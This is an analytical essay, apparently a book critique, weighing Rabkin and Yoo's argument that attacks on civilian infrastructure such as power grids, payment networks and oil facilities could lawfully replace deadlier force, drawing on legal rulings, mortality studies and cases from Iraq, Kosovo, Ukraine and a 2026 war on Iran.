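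The American-led strikes on the Islamic State's oil production and banks show how the readings differ. Fuel for the group's own vehicles contributes to military action under any reading, but oil it sells for cash does so only if paying for a war counts as contributing to it. Rabkin and Yoo support such strikes but dislike the legal argument for them. They find the American formula so vague that it might cover almost anything, and would prefer that governments admit they attack civilian targets to apply pressure.

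The cyber version may need no new principle, depending on what "attack" means. The best-known guide, though not a treaty, is the *Tallinn Manual*, which legal experts meeting in Estonia with NATO's backing published in 2013 and expanded in 2017. It defines a cyber attack as an operation reasonably expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. Most of the experts would also count a loss of function as damage if repairs required new physical components. On that view, shutting down a payment network for three days is not an attack if the network then simply restarts, so the ban on attacking civilian objects does not apply.

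However, this opening is much narrower than the book's principle. Once planners can reasonably expect the shutdown to kill someone, it becomes an attack on a civilian object, whereas Rabkin and Yoo's test could allow 64 deaths in the example above. The ICRC rejects even the narrow opening, and can point out that the Protocol's Basic Rule covers "operations", a broader word than "attacks". The *Tallinn Manual* warns that shutting down a network shared with civilians could be as unlawful as bombing an entire city area. Nor would the opening cover a drone firing a missile at a telephone exchange.

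According to Rabkin and Yoo, other commentators would treat a sufficiently damaging cyber operation as an "armed attack" and therefore as subject to the principle of distinction. This conflates two legal terms. An "armed attack" under the UN Charter gives a state the right to use force in self-defense, while an "attack" under the Protocol is subject to the rules on targets. The *Tallinn Manual*'s experts disagreed about whether crashing a major stock exchange would be an armed attack, but that question is separate from whether the exchange is a lawful target.

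A more basic objection is that the law permits force only to defeat the enemy's armed forces, not to put direct political pressure on its government. The St Petersburg Declaration supports this view, as does Dinstein's exclusion of purely political advantages. Rabkin and Yoo reply that the restriction suits an all-out war, where destroying the enemy's army can win the war, but makes little sense when one state only wants another to stop a particular practice. They also note that the UN Charter lets the Security Council cut a country's communications and classes this as a measure short of armed force.

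The reply has some force, although individual states do not have the Security Council's power. The objection also has a practical basis, because a military campaign has a natural end when an army is defeated, but a government under pressure can keep refusing. If three days without payments fail to change its position, the same reasoning would justify extending the disruption to a week, and then attacking the power grid.

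### The power station at Hirgigo

Rabkin and Yoo want the US government to publicize a ruling that seems to endorse this kind of pressure. Ethiopian aircraft bombed Eritrea's Hirgigo power station on May 28, 2000, during the two countries' 1998–2000 war. In *Western Front, Aerial Bombardment and Related Claims* (2005), the Eritrea–Ethiopia Claims Commission held that the bombing was not unlawful. In the passage that Rabkin and Yoo quote, the commission reasoned that few military advantages are more evident than "effective pressure to end an armed conflict" that was adding to the casualties every day.

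The first half of the same sentence refers to economic losses "from attacks against military objectives". The commission applied both tests in article 52(2) and found that the station was a military objective, so it did not hold that Ethiopia could bomb a civilian object. Eritrea had not joined the Protocol, so the commission applied the definition as customary law. It reasoned that power stations usually qualify because a state at war needs them for communications, transport and industry, but that a station supplying only hospitals or other humanitarian services does not.

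The award still partly supports Rabkin and Yoo's argument. The commission treated economic pressure on Eritrea to end the war as a "definite military advantage", the second test in article 52(2). That is hard to reconcile with Dinstein's view that political gains do not count. But the commission left the first test in place, and a payment network that serves only civilians would fail it.

The award is also a fragile precedent. In *Critiquing the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission's Interpretation of the Rules*, Andemariam, Tesfalidet and Affa (2025) note that it was the only one of the commission's fifteen awards that was not unanimous, and they question both its reading of the Protocol and its handling of the evidence. If pressure to end a war counts as a military advantage, destroying almost anything valuable could pass the second test, and only the requirement that a target contribute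 effectively to military action would protect civilian property from attack.

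## Do attacks on infrastructure spare lives and end wars?

Rabkin and Yoo's test compares death tolls, so their proposal depends on facts as well as law. Blackouts, bombing campaigns and economic sanctions provide some evidence about whether attacks on property kill fewer people than the alternatives and whether they make governments concede.

### What a blackout does to people

In chapter 2, Rabkin and Yoo write that briefly knocking out a capital's electricity "will cause inconvenience to a large number of civilians". Vitkowsky (2017), a lawyer who then chaired a national security law group at the Federalist Society, an association of conservative lawyers, calls their book "fine and serious" but objects to the word "inconvenience". In *Will Emerging Weapons Change the Law of War?*, he argues that disabling a power system almost inevitably kills people, because traffic lights go dark, ambulances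 arrive late and hospital equipment stops. While he was writing, Texas hospitals were evacuating infants from intensive care ahead of Hurricane Harvey, for fear that a power cut would stop their respirators.

Deaths caused by power loss are easiest to measure in peacetime, when no fighting is killing people at the same time. Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power for about ten hours on April 28, 2025. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, used daily deaths from 2010 to 2024 to predict how many people would have died that week without the blackout. From April 28 to 30, Spain had 167 more deaths than predicted, with a 95 percent interval of 28 to 300. More than half of the excess deaths were among people aged 85 and over. Officials had attributed only seven Spanish deaths to the blackout.

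Portugal showed no clear rise, and over the full week Spain's excess shrank to 72 deaths, with an interval that easily includes zero. Some of the dead may have been frail enough to have died within days anyway. In *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025) used Spain's own monitoring system and reached a similar but less certain estimate of 147 excess deaths over three days, with an interval from 35 fewer deaths than expected to 330 more.

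Anderson and Bell (2012) estimated that a two-day blackout in New York in August 2003 caused about 90 excess deaths, roughly three times Spain's toll relative to population. Deaths from disease rose by 25 percent and accidental deaths by 122 percent. Nursing home residents are especially vulnerable. After Hurricane Irma struck Florida, residents of nursing homes that lost power were about 25 percent more likely to die within a week than residents of homes that kept it, according to *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations*. But *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* found that an outage around Tokyo had little effect on deaths.

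The Spanish estimate implies about 35 deaths when scaled to a country of ten million people, and the New York estimate implies about 110. In the invented example of the barracks, bombing would kill 65 people. Cutting the power instead would kill about 30 fewer people if the Spanish estimate applied, but about 45 more if the New York estimate did. To choose the less deadly attack, a planner would have to know in advance which blackout the power cut would resemble.

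The proposal is strongest for cyber attacks that the attacker can reverse. In December 2015 Russian hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies for up to six hours, and nobody has publicly linked a death to the outage. But the hackers also wiped computers and corrupted the devices that controlled substations remotely. The outage was short because Ukrainian engineers could still drive to the substations and close the breakers by hand.

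### When the power stays off

Bombed power stations take much longer to repair. In 1991 the American-led coalition destroyed most of Iraq's generating capacity, and water pumping and sewage treatment failed as a result. That year an international team interviewed mothers in 271 clusters of households across the country. *Effect of the Gulf War on infant and child mortality in Iraq* (1992) reports that the death rate among children under five was 3.2 times higher after the war began than before. It estimates that there were more than 46,900 extra child deaths between January and August.

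The survey attributes the deaths to the war and trade sanctions together, so the figure is not a death toll for the bombing of the grid. The regional pattern also points to other causes. Child mortality rose by a factor of 5.3 in the north and 3.4 in the south, but only 1.7 in Baghdad. Saddam Hussein's army crushed uprisings in the north and south that spring and drove huge numbers of people from their homes. Still, *Health and Welfare in Iraq after the Gulf Crisis 1991* warned that children would die by the thousands unless Iraq quickly obtained food, medicine, and spare parts for its power, water and sewage systems.

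It is less clear how long the rise in child mortality lasted. *Morbidity and Mortality among Iraqi Children from 1990 to 1998* (1999) found no agreement on the size of the increase or its causes. In 2017 the demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli argued that the Iraqi government had manipulated the best-known later survey, and that child mortality did not rise greatly under sanctions. Their argument rules out the largest estimates, but not a sharp rise in 1991 itself.

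Ukraine has endured repeated attacks of this kind since October 2022. *Winter's Toll* reports severe damage to 40 percent of the country's thermal generation, where winter temperatures are typically below freezing. The UN's human rights monitors in Ukraine counted nine large waves of strikes on the power system between March and August 2024, and found reasonable grounds to believe that several aspects of the campaign violated the law of war. Deaths caused by the outages are hard to separate from the war's other deaths, and a commander trying to apply Rabkin and Yoo's test would face the same difficulty, even after the attack.

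### Sanctions as the alternative

Rabkin and Yoo reply that the usual alternative is also deadly. Western governments that are reluctant to use force turn to economic sanctions, which "punish entire populations". The book's example is Serbia in the early 1990s, where average income fell by half. Rabkin and Yoo suggest that drones and cyber attacks could put pressure on a government faster and with fewer unintended effects.

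Recent research makes this argument stronger than it was in 2017. *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot, 2025) compares death rates with and without sanctions in 152 countries between 1971 and 2021. It estimates that sanctions imposed by the United States or the European Union without the UN were associated with about 564,000 deaths a year between 2012 and 2021, more than five times the annual number of battle deaths. Children under five made up about half of the deaths attributed to sanctions over the whole period.

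The estimate is based on statistical comparisons between countries. Puzzlingly, Rodríguez and colleagues found no effect from UN sanctions, although Iraq and Haiti, two of the best-known cases of hardship under sanctions, were both under UN embargoes. *The impact of economic sanctions on health and health systems*, a review of earlier research, cites cross-country work that found large drops in life expectancy from UN sanctions.

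If the figures are even roughly right, a three-day shutdown of a payment network could be far less deadly than ten years of sanctions. But sanctions kill by cutting government revenue and imports of medicine and food, and destroying an export industry would do the same. The harm also grows with time. Rodríguez and colleagues estimate that economic sanctions raised infant mortality by about 6 percent in their first three years and by more than 10 percent from the seventh year on. This favors brief, reversible attacks and is a strong argument against destroying an oil terminal that will take years to rebuild. The comparison helps Rabkin and Yoo only if attacks replace sanctions, but Iraq and Serbia suffered both.

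### Does hardship make governments concede?

The claim also depends on whether these attacks help end wars, since an attack that achieves nothing saves no lives, even if it kills few people. The best-known study of the question is *Bombing to Win* (1996) by Robert Pape, a political scientist at the University of Chicago. Pape examined more than thirty air campaigns and distinguished punishment, which aims to make civilians suffer until their government gives in, from denial, which aims to convince a government that its military strategy will fail. He found that denial sometimes worked but punishment almost never did.

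In 2001, Michael Horowitz and Dan Reiter statistically analyzed 53 attempts at coercion from the air between 1917 and 1999. Coercion was more likely to succeed when the target's forces were vulnerable, but the vulnerability of its civilians made no difference. This makes sense because leaders usually start wars over things they value more than electricity, and both they and their armies have generators.

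Rabkin and Yoo mention the debate over "bombing to win" but put it aside. They also concede that destroying nonmilitary resources may harden a nation at war and make compromise more difficult.

In the Second World War, the German Blitz destroyed over a million British homes and killed 43,000 people, by the book's figures, but Britain fought on. The US Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that Allied bombing killed about 305,000 civilians in Germany and 330,000 in Japan. Rabkin and Yoo themselves point out that Germany surrendered only after Allied armies had taken its major cities. They credit the atomic bombs with ending the war against Japan and making an invasion unnecessary. Pape gives more weight to the naval blockade and the Soviet attack in Manchuria, which left Japan's leaders with no workable plan of defense. If Rabkin and Yoo are right about Japan, the atomic bombs still ended the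 war by mass killing, which their proposal forbids.

A better reply is that most of these campaigns were part of large wars over large demands, whereas Rabkin and Yoo have smaller disputes in mind. They say, for example, that the American bombing of Libya in 1986 forced the country to reduce its support for terrorism. But two years later a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people, and a court convicted a Libyan intelligence officer of the murders.

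### Kosovo

Kosovo is much stronger evidence for Rabkin and Yoo's side. In 1999 NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days to make President Slobodan Milosevic withdraw his forces from Kosovo, and he withdrew them without NATO launching a ground invasion. Besides the army, NATO hit ministries, bridges, power stations, television transmitters and a tractor factory. Rabkin and Yoo put the civilian death toll at about 500 and say the campaign succeeded in coercing Serbia from the air.

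Rabkin and Yoo also accuse military lawyers of turning "somersaults" to present civilian targets as military ones. NATO justified bombing the tractor factory because it also made parts for tanks, and said that blackouts disrupted Serbian military operations. But General Michael Short, who ran the air campaign, said openly that he had wanted the power and water off from the first night, so that Belgrade's leading citizens would ask Milosevic why they were suffering. Rabkin and Yoo are clearly right about the motive, but the legal test still imposed a limit, because NATO had to identify some military use for each target.

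NATO first attacked the power grid in early May with graphite filaments, which short-circuit equipment without destroying it. This was almost exactly the kind of reversible attack that Rabkin and Yoo recommend. Serbian engineers restored most of the supply within about a day, and later that month NATO switched to explosives. Attacks on some other targets killed people, including 16 employees at the state television headquarters in April.

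Scholars still disagree about why Milosevic gave in. Stephen Hosmer concluded in a 2001 study for the RAND Corporation that the main reasons were damage to infrastructure and the fear of much heavier bombing. His conclusion is the best support for the proposal. Other scholars stress that Russia stopped backing Milosevic, that NATO was beginning to talk seriously about an invasion, and that the final terms were milder than the ones he had rejected in March. The final terms put Kosovo under the UN and no longer gave NATO troops access to all of Yugoslavia.

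All of these pressures peaked within a few weeks, so we cannot tell from one war which of them was decisive. Hosmer's explanation is also hard to reconcile with General Short's plan. If Milosevic gave in because he feared losing what NATO had not yet destroyed, then destroying it all on the first night would have removed that leverage. Thomas Schelling, the economist whose theory of bargaining Rabkin and Yoo rely on, made the same point about threats in general.

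Coercion also takes time, and people die in the meantime. During the 78 days of bombing, Serbian forces drove more than 800,000 Albanians out of Kosovo and killed thousands. A count of lives would have to include these deaths, along with an estimate of how many people would have died if NATO had invaded early or not intervened.

### How precise are precise weapons?

The claim that new weapons spare bystanders rests largely on the record of drones. Rabkin and Yoo report that American drones in Pakistan killed 2,789 militants and 158 civilians between 2006 and 2015, or about one civilian in nineteen deaths. But later in the same chapter they cite outside estimates of over 3,000 suspected militants and over 1,000 civilians killed across the Middle East and East Africa, or about one civilian in four deaths. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British newsroom that compiled press and field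 reports, counted between 424 and 969 civilian deaths in Pakistan alone.

The counts differ partly because it is often unclear who the dead were. The New York Times reported in 2012 that American officials counted all men of military age in a strike zone as militants unless evidence showed otherwise after their deaths. But even the highest of these estimates is far lower than the toll of bombing a city, and Rabkin and Yoo are right that a drone can wait for a target to be alone.

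A drone cannot correct a mistake about what the target is. In May 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The bombs were accurate, but the CIA had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency.

In a far worse case, one strike in the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026 killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Newsweek reported in November in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. With Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that uses AI to help select targets, American forces had hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

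Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model, Claude. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. So it is still unclear whether AI caused the error. Old intelligence could mislead a human planner just as easily, although a planner who must approve a thousand targets in a day has little time to check each one.

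Minab weakens the case for the proposal more than the case for drones. If planners can misidentify a building, they are even more likely to err in the forecasts that Rabkin and Yoo's test requires. Vitkowsky similarly criticizes the book for treating precision in hitting a target as if it brought precision in political effects. A strike that planners meant as a restrained signal could start a full-scale war.

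Computer code can also miss its target. Vitkowsky's longer review for the Federalist Society, *Cyber, Robotic, and Space Weapons in International Conflict*, lists attacks that spread to other computers, including Stuxnet and NotPetya. Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel reportedly aimed at Iran's uranium centrifuges, infected machines around the world but damaged almost nothing else, because its makers had programmed it to act only on a particular kind of equipment. NotPetya, which Russian military hackers released in Ukraine in 2017, wiped almost every computer it reached and paralyzed shipping terminals and drug makers in other countries. A careful state can build a precise cyber weapon, but a rule permitting cyber attacks would also apply to less careful states.

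### When the other side applies the same rule

Russia's strikes on the Ukrainian grid are the hardest test of the proposal, because an aggressor carried them out. In March 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for two Russian commanders, Sergei Kobylash of the air force and Viktor Sokolov of the navy. In June it added Sergei Shoigu, who was defense minister during the strikes, and Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff. The warrants cover attacks on power plants and substations between October 2022 and March 2023.

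The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the men were responsible for directing attacks at civilian objects. They added that even if some of the installations were military objectives, the expected harm to civilians was clearly excessive. Rabkin and Yoo's principle allows attacks on civilian objects, so it would remove the first charge as it stands. On the second, judges would have to decide whether the harm significantly outweighed the benefit of ending the war sooner.

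The Russian campaign was wrong under their principle. Russia blacked out Ukrainian cities while continuing to shell towns and fight along the whole front, so the blackouts did not replace deadlier attacks. The strikes came in winter, when losing heat and power is most dangerous. Ukraine did not give in, so the suffering did not shorten the war either.

But the Russian commanders could have argued in October 2022 that a few weeks of blackouts would force Ukraine to negotiate and save tens of thousands of soldiers on both sides. A prosecutor would have had to show that this forecast was dishonest or unreasonable, whereas the charge of attacking civilian objects requires no judgment about how the war might have ended. Rabkin and Yoo would probably reply that Russia ignored the existing rule anyway, and that restrictive law constrains only the states that obey it. They quote Winston Churchill's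 complaint about having all the disadvantages of being the gentleman while the enemy has all the advantages of being the cad.

The war also gives this reply some support. Ukraine has sent drones against Russian oil refineries and export terminals to reduce the income that pays for the invasion. These attacks have killed far fewer people than the fighting at the front, and they are closer to what Rabkin and Yoo recommend than anything Russia has done. But Ukraine does not need their principle to justify strikes on refineries that fuel the Russian army, and the American doctrine on war-sustaining objects would cover the export terminals.

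Fairley draws the opposite lesson from Ukraine in *A Part of Modern Life So Essential*. He wants to change the law of war to punish the destruction of power grids, and hopes this would deter it. A flat ban would be easier to apply than a comparison of lives saved and lost, but it would also forbid a short, well-planned shutdown that saved lives.

The Modern War Institute, a research center at the US Military Academy, argues that cheap precision weapons have permanently shifted the balance between attackers and defenders, and that centralized power grids cannot survive this shift. It sees the 2026 war on Iran as confirmation. The argument challenges Rabkin and Yoo's expectation that the United States and its allies will benefit most from the new weapons, though they admit that nobody yet knows which nations will gain. Rich countries with highly connected economies have the most to lose if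 attacks on power and payments become normal.

The war on Iran also brought coercion through blackouts into American planning. Reader Supported News' *Why Trump's Power-Grid Bombing Plan Risks Catastrophe* warned that destroying Iran's grid would kill thousands, and that Iran would retaliate against the Gulf states, infrastructure across the region and possibly Americans. It compared this to the Blitz, which led Britain to bomb German cities far more heavily. Destroying a national grid goes well beyond the few days without electricity that Rabkin and Yoo suggested for Iran in 2017. But an Iranian commander choosing targets in the Gulf could also claim to be applying their test.
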